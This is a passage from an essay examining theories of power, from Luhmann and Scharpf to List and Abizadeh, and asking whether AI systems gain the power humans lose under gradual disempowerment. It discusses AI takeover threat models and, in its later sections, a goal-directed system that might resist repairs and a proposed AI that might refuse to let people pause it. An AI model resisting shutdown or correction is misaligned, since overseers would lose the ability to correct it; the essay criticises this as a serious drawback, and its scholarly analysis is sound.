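Luhmann began by attacking what he called the classical theory of power, in an article called *Klassische Theorie der Macht* (Luhmann, 1969). He made a similar case in *Macht im System* (Luhmann, 2013), a book that he wrote in the late 1960s but did not publish in his lifetime. There he collects definitions by Hobbes, Weber, Dahl and others, and finds six assumptions behind them:

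1. Power causes people to do things.
2. What they would have done otherwise is already settled, and others can know it.
3. People have fixed needs.
4. Power is what decides a conflict.
5. Power is a possession.
6. Power belongs to a closed system, in which its total is constant and it forms a hierarchy: if A has power over B, and B over C, then A has power over C.

Luhmann thought these assumptions supported one another, so an objection to one weakened them all. For example, if power is a possession, people can hand it over but cannot increase it by doing so. He quoted Locke's remark that nobody can transfer "more power than he has in himself". And if power is whatever decides a fight, anything that improves one side's chances must worsen the other's. On this view, even a slightly stronger side has all the power, because the weaker side would lose.

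Luhmann objects to the first assumption on the grounds that every action has countless causes. A driver stops at a red light because the police might fine him, but also because his parents taught him to, his brakes work and a lorry is coming. Saying that the power of the police made him stop singles out one of these causes, and Luhmann thought people tend to see power where they expect to find it. This warning applies to AI, since a newspaper may credit a famous chief executive with a result that nobody at the company intended.

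Luhmann pointed out that power can run in a circle and is not always hierarchical. A boss has power over his subordinate, who has power over his wife, who has power over her friend, who has power over the boss. Democracies create such circles on purpose. Voters have power over politicians, politicians over the civil service, and the civil service over voters.

Luhmann found the idea of a fixed total behind several common political warnings, for example that stronger ministries must weaken parliament, or that party leaders can gain power only at the expense of members. He cited the Shapley–Shubik index as a rare case in which Shapley and Shubik had thought the assumption through, and noted that they applied it to a specially organised committee and not to power as it occurs naturally. He did not think the assumption was always wrong, but anyone who uses it has to say what sort of system would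 make it true. A parliament with 600 seats is such a system, because a party can win a seat only if another loses one. Rules can also make power rather like a possession, as when an American president's powers pass to his successor at noon on 20 January.

Few writers hold all six assumptions, so the "classical theory" is partly Luhmann's own construction. He also exaggerated how closely the assumptions depend on one another. Baldwin showed that Dahl treated power as a cause without implying a fixed total, so one can reject the fixed total and keep Dahl's definition.

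### How a boss and a subordinate can both gain power

Luhmann thought that when people depend more on each other, each can become both more powerful and more dependent. Mile (2021) writes in *How to Conceptualise Power?* that Luhmann applied this to organisations in his 1969 article, where he argued that superiors and subordinates can both gain power if they deal with each other more intensively.

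Suppose Ruth runs a city's health department and Tom inspects restaurants for her. At first they speak once a year. Ruth decides which district Tom covers, and his annual report influences one decision of hers, the size of next year's budget. Then they start to meet every morning. Ruth can now send Tom to particular restaurants, tell him what to look for and have him go back the next day. She also relies on what he tells her when she decides which kitchens to close, whom to hire and what to ask the council for. Each can affect more of what the other does, and neither has taken this power from the other. (The restaurant owners may feel that it has come partly from them.)

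The American psychologist Arnold Tannenbaum found some evidence of this in organisations. In the 1950s and 1960s he asked members of trade unions, firms and voluntary associations how much influence people at each level had. The total varied, and in a study of the League of Women Voters, members of the more effective local branches reported more influence overall. But these were people's impressions, and he could not have detected a fixed total, even if there were one, with a questionnaire on which everyone could tick "a great deal".

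People can also claim such shared gains falsely. Luhmann mentions in a footnote that the communist doctrine of democratic centralism denies that power is a fixed sum, because it promises to strengthen power both from the top down and from the bottom up. East Germany's ruling party professed this doctrine for forty years, while its ordinary members decided very little.

If the city replaces Tom with cameras and an AI system, he and Ruth lose their power over each other, though she may control the restaurants better. As with Giddens's narrow sense of power, losing power in this sense would be a poor reason to call her a loser.

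### Power as communication

Luhmann set out his theory of power in *Macht* ("Power") (1975). It appeared in English in 1979 and again in a revised translation, *Trust and Power* (Luhmann, 2017). He kept Parsons's idea that power is a generalized medium, like money, but treated it as a medium of communication. Mile explains that its function is to make it more likely that one person will base his actions on what another has decided.

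Power does this through a sanction that both sides would rather avoid. Suppose a manager tells a clerk to work on Saturday. The clerk wants the day off, but he doesn't want to lose his job. The manager doesn't want to dismiss him either, because finding a replacement would take weeks. As long as the clerk minds the dismissal more than the manager does, he will probably come in. Guzzini (2001), in *Another sociology for IR?*, compares this with asymmetrical interdependence in international relations, where a state has power over another that would suffer more if their relationship broke down.

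If the clerk gets a better offer elsewhere, he can tell the manager to go ahead and dismiss him. The manager must then back down or carry out the threat, and either way the clerk does not work on Saturday, so the manager's power has failed. The same can happen between states. In November 1990 the United Nations Security Council authorised force against Iraq unless it left Kuwait by 15 January. Iraq stayed, and a coalition drove its army out. On Luhmann's account, the coalition needed force because power had already failed.

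Luhmann did not count the offer of a reward as power, because he wanted to keep power distinct from money and love. But once people rely on a reward, the prospect of losing it can become a threat, as with the allowance from the ruler who needed nobody.

His definition also requires that people be able to disobey. Mile says that if someone cannot act against a demand, there is no need for power. A driver who keeps to 30 miles an hour for fear of a fine is subject to power. If the law requires a device that stops his car from going any faster, he has no decision left for anyone to influence. A government that replaced all its fines with such devices would have more control over its roads but less power in Luhmann's sense, and the drivers would not have gained the power it lost.

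This is a loss of power with no human winner, but only because of how Luhmann defines power. It does not follow that people are freer or the government weaker. AI-run systems could control people largely in this way, by refusing a payment, locking a door or never showing an option. Luhmann's definition explains well why people obey, but it does not cover control that makes obedience unnecessary.

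### No top and no centre

Luhmann's larger claim concerns how modern society is organised. In what he called functional differentiation, society divides into systems such as politics, the economy, law and science. Each deals with one kind of question in its own terms, using a basic distinction that he called a code. The example of a new drug shows how the codes differ:

| System | Code | What it asks about the drug |
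|---|---|---|
| Science | true or false | Did the trial show that it works? |
| Law | legal or illegal | May the company sell it? |
| Economy | payment or no payment | Will anyone buy it? |
| Politics | government or opposition | Who will gain support by backing it? |

An answer in one system does not settle the question in another. Parliament can fund a trial of the drug or ban it, but a vote cannot determine whether the drug works. Similarly, a fall in a company's share price is not a legal reason to find it guilty. The systems still depend heavily on one another, since science needs money and companies need enforceable contracts.

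According to *Democratic and Authoritarian Political Systems in 21st Century World Society*, premodern states stood at the apex of a hierarchical society and dominated all its groups. Luhmann described modern society as a "Gesellschaft ohne Spitze und ohne Zentrum" (a society without a top and without a centre), a phrase quoted in a thesis by Berghofer. Politics is one system among several in modern society. It produces decisions that bind everyone, but it cannot determine how the other systems respond to them.

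A government that wants more housing might subsidise mortgages. Banks, builders and buyers then respond in economic terms, which may raise prices instead of producing more houses. Luhmann called this an irritation, meaning that one system disturbs another, which then reacts according to its own logic. Mayntz and Scharpf (2005), in *Politische Steuerung*, recall that he likened economic policy to a Hopi rain dance and the welfare state to an attempt to get more milk by inflating the cows.

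Luhmann could have agreed with Mills that a few people can start a war. But being able to start a war, and even destroy a society with it, doesn't make them able to direct everything that follows in the economy, science and family life.

### Why people are not parts of society

Luhmann notoriously placed human beings outside society. He thought that social systems consist of communications, and that people belong to the environment of those systems. His reason was that thoughts stay in the mind of the person who has them. If a minister signs a treaty while thinking about something else, the treaty is just as valid. The signature is what counts in politics and law, and what happens next depends on how others respond to it.

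In their introduction to *Trust and Power*, Christian Morgner and Michael King call it a fundamental misreading to see this as anti-humanist. They explain that social systems could not exist without people, but that communications get their meaning from the communications that follow them, and no individual or group can fix that meaning by an act of will. In *Social Systems* (1984), Luhmann argued that people have more freedom as part of society's environment than they would as parts of society, including the freedom to be irrational. For example, a person who works as a judge can be quite unlike a judge at home, because she is not a part that has to fit the whole.

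On Luhmann's view, humanity has never held the power of society as a whole, because there is no position from which anyone could exercise it. The claim that AI had taken control of society from humans would therefore be wrong about the past, whatever was true of AI. Kulveit and colleagues could accept this, because their argument starts from institutions' need for people and does not assume that people were ever in charge of the whole. Luhmann's theory raises a similar question about how much social systems depend on human minds to keep going.

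### Communication with algorithms

The Italian sociologist Elena Esposito, who studied under Luhmann, has applied his theory to this question. In *Artificial Communication* (2022) she argues that recent algorithms are important because people can communicate with them, not because they have become intelligent. People can learn something from a partner without knowing what goes on in the partner's mind. Luhmann thought communication happens when someone understands a message as a message, and this does not require the two sides to think alike, or even both to think.

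Her example is Google's search engine, which originally ranked a web page partly by how many other pages linked to it. Millions of people had made those links for their own reasons, and none of them had decided which page should come first. A user who types in a question still gets a useful and often surprising answer. The algorithm uses the judgements people made when they created the links, without understanding the pages or the question. The user is the one who makes sense of the answer.

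In Esposito's account, therefore, people produce the material that algorithms learn from, and they make sense of the results. As long as both are true, more communication with machines does not make people unnecessary, even if the machines produce most of the messages.

AI could reduce the role of human minds in communication. A company's AI system might send an insurer a claim for a flooded warehouse, and the insurer's system might read the letter, check the policy and pay, without anyone at either firm looking at it. The systems might also learn mostly from earlier exchanges of this kind. It is unclear whether this would still be communication in Luhmann's theory. He defined understanding partly by what follows a message, and the payment shows that the insurer's system treated the letter as a claim. But he also thought that communication depends on human minds to perceive it.

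If communication requires minds, the two insurance systems affect people without communicating with them, so they are not part of society, and society would shrink as machines took over its business. If communication does not require minds, society could keep growing while people understood less and less of it. The difference matters to a theorist, but the warehouse owner has lost about as much influence in either case.

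A small part of the economy already continues without anyone's attention. In 2014 a repairman found a woman's body in the garage of her house in Pontiac, Michigan. She had probably died about five years earlier, and her bank had kept paying her bills automatically until her account was empty. The companies had no reason to notice, because they needed only payment from her. A criminal court depends much more closely on minds, and would stop if its judges and lawyers stayed at home.

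One could compare systems by asking how long each would continue if people stopped attending to it. But a system can depend on people's minds without giving them any influence. Advertising, for example, needs people to look at it, but most of them have no say in what it shows. So when a system comes to depend less on people, they lose a possible source of leverage, but the dependence that remains is weak evidence that they still have power.

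### Scharpf's reply

At a congress of German political scientists in 1988, Fritz Scharpf debated Luhmann's claim that politics cannot steer the rest of society. He published his side in *Politische Steuerung und politische Institutionen* (Scharpf, 1989). He agreed that no single actor could steer a modern society, but argued that several governments, firms and associations, each with some of the means to do so, can take account of one another and sometimes get the result they want.

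Scharpf thought Luhmann had focused on systems and overlooked the people and organisations that work in them. A company has to communicate in legal as well as financial terms, so it has a legal department. A large research institute often has both a scientific and a commercial director. Politicians can guess what currency speculators will do when interest rates change without speculating themselves. Scharpf accepted that communication between systems is often difficult, but saw no reason to conclude that it is impossible in theory.

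In his view, governments have most influence over sectors made up of formal organisations, such as health care, schools, energy and telecommunications. This is because these organisations depend on law and money, the tools a government has. When a ministry requires doctors to have certain qualifications, hospitals generally hire doctors who have them.

Scharpf also used game theory to question the idea that nobody chooses a bad collective result. In a prisoner's dilemma, all the players may dislike the outcome, but they can predict it. He argued that, by the standards lawyers apply to intent, people who foresee a result and go ahead anyway have willed it. The directors of the two insurers that stopped checking their AI could therefore not blame competition. This is a good argument when there are two firms, but it is weaker when there are two thousand, because each firm's choice then makes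 almost no difference.

Luhmann attacked the idea that power has a fixed total, but Scharpf objected that Luhmann's own account of politics treats it as a zero-sum game. Luhmann's code for politics is government or opposition, and only one side can be in government. Scharpf argued that this leaves out much of what politicians do, such as bargaining in federal states and coalitions, where the parties compete and cooperate at once. Luhmann could answer that his code describes a contest for office, which does have a fixed total, and that his theory of power does not assume one. But then the code cannot be used to work out how much a political system can do.

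Luhmann's general answer, which Mayntz and Scharpf quote, was that anyone who puts a purpose into the world must then play with that purpose against the world, and it cannot turn out as he thinks. They see no reason to disagree, but they point out that Austria, Sweden and Germany coped with inflation and unemployment in the 1970s much better than other countries, though none of them fully controlled the outcome. They compare governments to sailing boats with unreliable compasses in changeable weather, which may arrive late or not at all but, unlike rafts, can still be steered.

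The evidence favours Scharpf's view that steering is possible. It does not show that steering is common, and he conceded that failures outnumber successes. Luhmann's claim survives only in a weaker form, which is that a government can change the conditions under which a bank or a laboratory acts but cannot act in its place.

If governments can steer a little, they can also lose that ability. Mayntz and Scharpf think that Western governments have already lost some of it through their own decisions. After the Second World War, they could manage their national economies partly because they controlled the movement of capital across borders. When they abolished those controls, investors could move their money to wherever it earned most, and governments had to compete for it. The governments had wanted this, though they may have misjudged the consequences. The loss had human winners, since the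 owners of capital gained choices that the state had denied them.

AI could weaken the conditions Scharpf relied on. Officials can steer currency traders because they can guess how traders will react. If AI systems do the trading and change their strategies every few weeks, officials may no longer be able to guess. A law can bind a hospital because the hospital needs its licence and its funding, but an AI-run firm that could move its operations abroad overnight might not need either from any particular state.

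Some governments might instead use AI to create the centre that Luhmann thought modern society lacked. Scharpf noted that totalitarian states have stronger means of intervention than democracies, which limit themselves partly out of principle. The Soviet party could decide what geneticists taught and which firms received steel, but it could not make bad biology true or a planned economy efficient. If it failed partly because it had too little information, a government with far better systems might succeed where it did not. The absence of a centre may therefore be an achievement of particular constitutions as well as a feature of modern life. If a government did create one, there would probably be a human winner, at least at first.

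### Who could say that something was lost?

Habermas raised a more philosophical objection in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985). If each system judges itself in its own terms, and nobody can speak for society as a whole, then nobody can say that society has gone wrong. An economy in which machines paid one another and people starved would be working, by its own code, as long as the payments went through. *Systems theory and legal theory*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, similarly describes Luhmann's theory as leaving no place for a human consciousness that could measure a system's truth. On this reading, a protest can at most inform the system of slight friction with its environment.

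Luhmann answered that critics are inside society too. Someone who condemns the economy in the name of reason does so in a newspaper, a university or a party, and others can examine why she sees it as she does. He applied this to himself, and called sociology "nothing but a milieu of its own". This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to judge society from outside it. But a critic inside society can still say that people are hungry, as long as she cares about something other than whether payments continue.

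Habermas agreed with Luhmann that no central body controls a modern society, but he thought public debate lets its members form a rough common view of how it is going. His account gives a clearer idea of what AI might take away. If AI systems wrote most of what people read about politics, citizens might lose the ability to form that common view, and so to recognise together what else they had lost.

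Guzzini thinks that Luhmann's later theory favours the status quo for a related reason. When we say that someone has power, we often mean that he could have acted otherwise and should answer for what he did. Luhmann came to tie power to politics alone and also denied that politics stands above the other systems. Guzzini argues that power could have kept an important place in the theory if Luhmann had taken only one of these steps, but that together they put many issues beyond the reach of politics and of anyone's responsibility. If an AI company's decisions belong to the economy, and power belongs to politics, it becomes hard even to ask whether the company has too much power. Guzzini prefers Luhmann's earlier account of power as communication, which avoids this result.

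Read complained that Parsons could not say what individuals gain or lose when a society's power changes. The complaint applies at least as strongly to Luhmann, since Parsons did count citizens as members of the society whose power he described. Luhmann could answer that he never set out to explain what happens to individuals, and that a theory of communication does not demean the people who communicate. That is true, but it means we cannot learn from his theory whether a clerk, a minister or humanity in general has become less powerful.

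Luhmann's theory does begin to answer this, because he asked how far each system includes people. Scharpf notes that in 1981 Luhmann expected the whole population to be drawn further into what each system provides. By the 1990s, after seeing the slums of South American cities, he was writing about people whom nearly every system excludes. Someone without an address may be unable to get identity papers. Without papers she cannot get a legal job, open a bank account or vote, and her children may not get into school, even if no single person has taken anything from her.

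Scharpf's note also mentions that people can belong to a system either as clients or as providers of its services. A teacher who sees her doctor is a provider in education and a client in medicine. Gradual disempowerment could leave her fully included as a client, with excellent medicine, a reliable income and a vote, while AI systems did the teaching, healing, judging and governing. Luhmann's theory gives no total for what people would have lost, but one could count the roles in which they still provided something.

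## Whether AI systems gain the power that humans lose

If AI systems did most of a country's teaching, judging and governing, many people would say that the systems now had the power. Someone who believes that power has a fixed total must agree, because if humans as a group have less power than before, something that is not human must have gained exactly what they lost. This account works only if AI systems can hold power. In the example of the three voters, their loss was a transfer only if the device that settled most of their business counted as a holder of power.

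It is more useful to ask what properties something needs to hold power, and then see what qualifies, than to define power so that AI systems do or don't have it.

### Three tests for holding power

Each of the following four things affects what happens. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees. A supermarket chain makes a dairy accept a lower price for its milk. In the wider milk market, prices fall so far that another dairy closes. An AI agent buys milk for a group of small shops, whose owners have told it to keep costs down and left it to work out how.

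Weber's test, which the Substack post *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* adapts for AI, is whether something has a will that can prevail despite resistance. The supermarket chain passes if a company can have a will, because the dairy objected and gave in. The market fails because nobody willed the general fall in prices. The thermostat also fails, because although it keeps heating the room when someone opens a window, the will is the householder's. The AI agent may get its price by threatening to buy elsewhere, but it passes only if a goal that somebody gave it counts as a will.

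Bertrand Russell defined power in 1938 as the production of intended effects. His definition gives much the same results, but it also separates a powerful agent's intended effects from its accidental ones. If the AI agent's bargaining bankrupts three farms, it has greatly changed the farmers' lives, even though ruining them was not part of its goal.

In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) considers Russell's test too narrow. A prime minister who acts in a crisis may still be exercising power even if they cannot foresee any of the consequences. A mafia boss may also be exercising power when his men guess his wishes and carry them out before he says a word. Abizadeh instead proposes a "welcome test" of whether an outcome would come about if the agent favoured it.

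By the loosest test, anything that makes a difference to outcomes has power. All four examples pass this test, as would a hailstorm. Making a difference is not enough even for people, as an example from Abizadeh shows. A man takes out his wallet to give money to a beggar, and a thief sees it and robs him. The man helped cause the robbery, but he did not exercise power in doing so.

| | A will that can prevail | Intended effects | A difference to outcomes |
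|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No, the householder intends them | Yes |
| Supermarket chain | Yes, if companies have wills | Yes, if companies have intentions | Yes |
| Milk market | No | No | Yes |
| AI purchasing agent | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |

Someone who believes the total amount of power is fixed cannot rely on the loosest test, because a drought that ruined every farmer in a region would then count as the winner. Read's condition excludes the drought, since he limits the question of whether power is a fixed sum to agents who desire, deliberate and choose. The AI purchasing agent compares suppliers and picks one, which looks much like deliberating and choosing. It is much harder to say whether it desires anything, and most of the disagreement about AI systems as holders of power stems from this question.

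### Companies as a precedent

We already credit some things with power that have no body and no feelings. The philosopher Christian List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that companies, courts and states can be agents in their own right, and that some AI systems can be too. For List, an agent is anything that

- has states that represent how things are,
- has states that represent how it would like them to be, and
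- can act on its surroundings to bring about what it wants, given what it believes.

The AI purchasing agent has a record of prices, an instruction to keep costs down and the ability to place orders, much as a company has accounts, a business plan and staff to carry it out.

A thermostat nearly meets these conditions too, since it registers the temperature, has a setting and switches the heating on. List's argument for taking group agency literally gives a reason to exclude it. He thinks we are provisionally justified in calling something an agent when we cannot explain its behaviour without doing so. Economists can hardly explain what a firm does without mentioning its aims, but we can fully explain how an old thermostat behaves by describing a strip of metal that bends in the heat. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street do not form an agent. In List's view, neither do workers on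 strike, because each worker still acts as an individual even though they act together.

List and Philip Pettit showed in their 2011 book on group agency that a company's decisions need not simply be those of its directors. Suppose a board will close a factory only if the factory loses money, cannot be repaired and has staff who could work elsewhere. The board votes on each condition separately.

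| | Loses money | Cannot be repaired | Staff could move | Would close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Eli | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fay | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the board closes the factory even though all three directors think it should stay open. The decision is the company's, not any one director's. But the directors still have some power, because they could all agree to drop the voting procedure.

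If companies can hold power, it is hard to exclude AI systems merely because people made them. List suggests that group agents are a kind of AI that runs on people instead of electronics. But because a company consists of people, its directors usually share in any power it gains. An AI system's human designers and owners are not parts of it, and it may go on running without them, so it could gain power that no human shared.

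Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, reach a similar conclusion more directly. They treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They count something as an actor if others have to organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or overrule it. In their view, a bank that freezes a customer's account because a fraud-detection system flagged a payment is responding to another actor's decision. They exclude markets because markets have no clear boundary and cannot make a particular decision or answer for one.

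This test is easy to apply, but it seems to count too many things as having power. Drivers organise their behaviour around a traffic light, treat red as an order and cannot overrule it, yet the power belongs to whoever set the lights. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that their claim concerns how AI systems function in institutions, not whether the systems have minds. Thinking of a fraud-detection system as an actor may well help a regulator, but it does not settle whether the system has gained the power that the bank's staff lost.

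### Goals that somebody else set

People usually leave AI systems off the list because they regard them as instruments. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) describes automated systems that are "used to exercise power over us" by determining what we may know, what we may have and what our options are. On this view, the dairy that gives in to the AI purchasing agent has really given in to the shop owners. Hipólito and Podosky (2025) point out in *Beyond control* that an AI system can also be hard to control without being an independent entity. They worry that talk of AI escaping human control distracts people from working out how to govern it.

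Chan and colleagues discuss a stronger version of this complaint, that AI agency is a myth that hides the people responsible. They agree that companies and developers must answer for what their systems do, but they think that people who deny AI agency on principle could never notice that they were giving up their own agency to machines. They add that calling something an agent does not excuse whoever put it to work, since employers can be liable for the harm their employees do.

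Like the agent, a supermarket's buyer pursues a goal that somebody else set, but we still say she has power over the dairies. List compares an AI system's designers with parents, who shape their children's aims but do not act through them once they have grown up. Who can change a goal now therefore seems to matter more than where it came from. If the shop owners can tell the agent tomorrow to buy only from local farms, and it does, it is exercising their power, but if they cannot change its goal or stop it, they can no longer claim that the power is really theirs.

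So the same loss of control that removes a human winner may create a non-human one, but control can also lapse when nothing with a goal is there to take over. A factory robot may run for months without an operator, but Chan and colleagues would not call it an agent, because it does only one job within the factory's walls. If its owners lost the manual and could no longer adjust it, they would lose control without the robot gaining any power.

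### Winning without wanting anything

A different objection is that AI systems have no interests for power to serve. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, considers a version that goes back to the philosopher John Haugeland. In this version, a system can pursue goals only if it "gives a damn", which requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales thinks the objection deserves some weight, but that future systems might be built to care, and that systems might be goal-driven enough to be dangerous without caring about anything.

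Companies are a less convincing precedent here. Nobody thinks a supermarket chain has feelings, but its shareholders may be pleased when milk gets cheaper, and a sceptic can say that the chain's interests are theirs. An AI system that was no longer under its owners' control would have nobody whose interests could be treated as its own. One can therefore consistently hold that companies have power and AI systems do not.

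Lukes's later definition of power includes an agent's ability to affect the interests of others as well as its ability to further its own. An AI system without interests could still affect ours, so it could have power under this definition if it counts as an agent.

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate having power from benefiting from it. As Abizadeh recalls, John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but he still had it. A chess program wins games without benefiting from winning, and an AI system might similarly win power in a struggle over resources without being better off. Knowing which agents have goals and the means to achieve them is enough to predict whose aims will shape the next ten years, and we need to know about interests only to say who is better off.

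It is reasonable to count an AI system as a holder of power if it pursues a goal across many situations and people can no longer change that goal. Not all software that influences events meets this description. Some systems will fall in between, because systems vary in how flexible they are and how much control their owners have over them.

### Does power migrate?

Writers on AI often say that power moves to machines. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, imagines a time when AI can match people at most intellectual work and helps governments decide how to spend money. People keep their votes and formal authority, "but actual power has migrated to optimization processes", which do not need anyone to take part.

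Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower dangers. In Sahoo's account, it disempowers people in three ways:

1. AI systems that compete for attention make dramatic events look more urgent than they are, and governments spend accordingly.
2. Each crisis takes staff and money from the offices that plan ahead, until nobody is left who could challenge the systems' advice.
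3. The values that people built into the systems stay fixed while people's own values change.

Each of these makes the others worse. In Sahoo's simulations, it takes 15 to 20 years for human capacity to fall too low to recover, or 25 to 35 years if people can contest decisions and some attention is reserved for important problems. These numbers are not much of a guide to what will happen, because they depend on the simulations' assumptions and nobody has yet measured how fast a ministry loses its capacity to question an AI system.

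In this account, the power that humans lose does not have to pass to anything else. When an economist who could forecast a banking crisis leaves a finance ministry because other work keeps interrupting her, the ministry loses an ability, but no optimisation process gains her skill. It is also unclear what would hold the power if it did pass. Sometimes Sahoo means the AI systems that write the recommendations, which might qualify because they have goals and boundaries. At other times the "process" seems to include the media, the budget rounds and the officials who react to both. A process that broad is more like a market, which greatly affects outcomes but has no will or intentions.

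Suppose a town uses sluice gates to decide which of its fields flood each winter. If a neighbouring town seizes the gates, power has moved to that town. If the gates rust open instead, the lowest fields flood every year. The town has lost the same control, but it would be odd to say that the river had gained it. Now suppose an AI system operates the gates, with the goal of keeping the river deep enough for barges, and the town can no longer change its instructions. This looks more like the neighbouring town seizing the gates than like the gates rusting open.

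One way to tell whether power has been transferred or simply lost is to block an outcome and see whether the system finds another way to reach it. The psychologist William James observed in 1890 that iron filings will press against a card that separates them from a magnet, whereas Romeo will find a way over the wall to Juliet. Suppose townspeople jam one of the gates on a river. If nothing is operating the gates, the water takes whatever course is left. If an AI system is operating them, it may open another gate to get the depth it needs, and if the townspeople jam that one too, it may order repairs. The more ways a system has to get the same result, the more sense it makes to say that it has taken control.

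Even then, the AI system may not have gained exactly what people lost. Bales raises this problem for anyone who says that power is zero-sum, because adding up different gains and losses requires a common measure. If a parole board hands its decisions to a scoring system, the system determines who goes free. But neither the system nor anyone else gains the board's ability to be moved by a prisoner's letter, or to decide after a scandal that it had misunderstood what parole was for. The system can also compare 100,000 cases in a minute, which the board never could.

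There may be no common measure for comparing the power humans lose with the power AI systems gain. Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give it without knowing something about its final goals. For example, a port is more useful than a forest to a system that ships copper, but less useful to one that protects owls. If we do not know an AI system's final goals, we may be unable to say how much power it has gained, let alone whether that amount equals our loss.

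One can describe the loss without this metaphor. Sienicki and Sienicki write that people may "transfer consequential decisions" to automated systems, but they define disempowerment by what people lose and cannot restore. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use AI assistants, likewise describes a narrowing range of actions through which people can influence the systems around them. It also predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems alone. When such a team takes a contract from a firm that employs only people, the team's human members may gain power for a while, even if their assistant already makes most of the decisions.

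### Four combinations and their remedies

Whether power has a fixed total and whether AI systems can hold it are separate questions, so there are four possible positions. Groups of people count as human here.

| | Only humans hold power | AI systems hold power too |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-sum | Humans cannot lose power collectively, and every case is one of concentration. Remedy: find the human winners and limit or redistribute their power. | AI systems win whatever humans lose. Remedy: take power back from the systems or put limits on it. |
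| Variable-sum | Humans can lose power together with nobody gaining it. Remedy: rebuild what people can do. | Humans can lose power whether or not AI systems gain any, and both can gain. Remedy: protect human power directly, and restrain AI systems where their gains threaten it. |

Someone who thinks that power is constant-sum and that only humans hold it will conclude, before looking for evidence, that any power some people lose has gone to other people. But if the owners of AI firms have lost control of their systems, a government that acted on this belief could spend years breaking up firms whose directors had no more control over those systems than their customers did.

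If the total amount of power is fixed and AI systems have a share of it, people can regain only what the systems lose. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recommend checks and balances among their four actors, which would suit this position, though they do not claim that power has a fixed total. James Madison expected the American version to work because officials would be ambitious enough to defend their own offices. An AI system that cannot be embarrassed or sent to prison may respond to checks differently, so the other three actors would need some direct means of altering it or switching it off. A fixed total also implies, implausibly, that if an AI system helped doctors cure more patients and became more capable itself, somebody else would have to lose power.

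If power is variable-sum and only humans hold it, there may be nobody to take lost power back from. Sahoo's proposals make most sense on this view, despite the talk of power migrating, because they would strengthen people's own capacities rather than take power from someone else. They include protected budgets for offices that plan ahead, and a rule that people must deliberate over the most important decisions themselves. Sahoo accepts that this would be slower and more wasteful, but argues that people lose the ability to deliberate if they do not use it.

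The last position allows the most outcomes. Bales notes that domination always has a loser, because it means having illegitimate power over somebody, but that someone can gain a general ability to get things done without anyone else losing. An AI system that invented a better way of mining might leave both itself and humans with more metal, or it might take the easiest deposits and leave humans with less. On this view, a gain by AI systems is neither necessary for a human loss nor proof of one, so to tell whether humans have lost power, one has to examine what they can still do.

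*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes building AI systems that measure human power and act to increase it. The systems might then gain power too, and the gap between them and individual people might widen. Such a system might refuse to let people pause it if it calculated that they would have less power while it was off. The paper leaves open whether this refusal would be undesirable. It seems a serious drawback, because people who suspected that the measure was wrong would have lost the simplest way of correcting it.

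The two variable-sum positions are more plausible, for reasons that do not depend on AI. Which of the two applies may differ from one system to the next, and this affects how hard it will be for people to recover the lost power. A system with a goal might resist repairs that would stop it from reaching that goal, whereas rusted gates would not. Bales adds that a very capable system might have nothing to fear from people and no use for their work, and so might have little reason to control them. Even then, the town would be at risk if the system needed the river.

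## Whether any human group is gaining now

Nobody publishes a measure of the total power humans hold, so the evidence about who is gaining it now is indirect. Most of it measures money, how many firms use AI, or how much computer code AI systems write. None of these is the same as power, since a company can earn billions and owe nearly all of it to its suppliers, and a secretary can type every word of a minister's letters without deciding what goes in them. The figures are still useful because they can help identify whose decisions to examine.

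### Revenue and spending

The most likely human winners are the people who run the largest AI companies, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has filed its prospectus confidentially, so most of what outsiders know about its revenue comes from leaks. In the table below, the first two rows come from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, the next two from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, and the last from Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

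| Company and period | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | about $17 billion | The company's report |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | One unnamed person; OpenAI declined to comment |
| OpenAI, annualised, September 2026 | close to $50 billion | Documents for investors, as the Financial Times reported |

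Revenue is much easier to measure than power, yet investors were wrong about OpenAI's by $20 billion. In late September, media reports put its annualised revenue, which is usually one month's sales multiplied up to a year, at $70 billion. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*, investors had heard that revenue had grown by 70% and applied that growth to August's figure of $40 billion. An unnamed person told CNBC instead that the $70 billion included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships.

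*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also made a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. The loss is weaker evidence against Anthropic gaining than it looks because, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, about $72.4 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which cost the company no cash.

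Four larger companies spend far more than either of these two earns. As of October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned a total of $720–740 billion in capital spending for 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Many investors disliked this spending. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their quarterly results. They still planned to spend another $232 billion by the end of the year.

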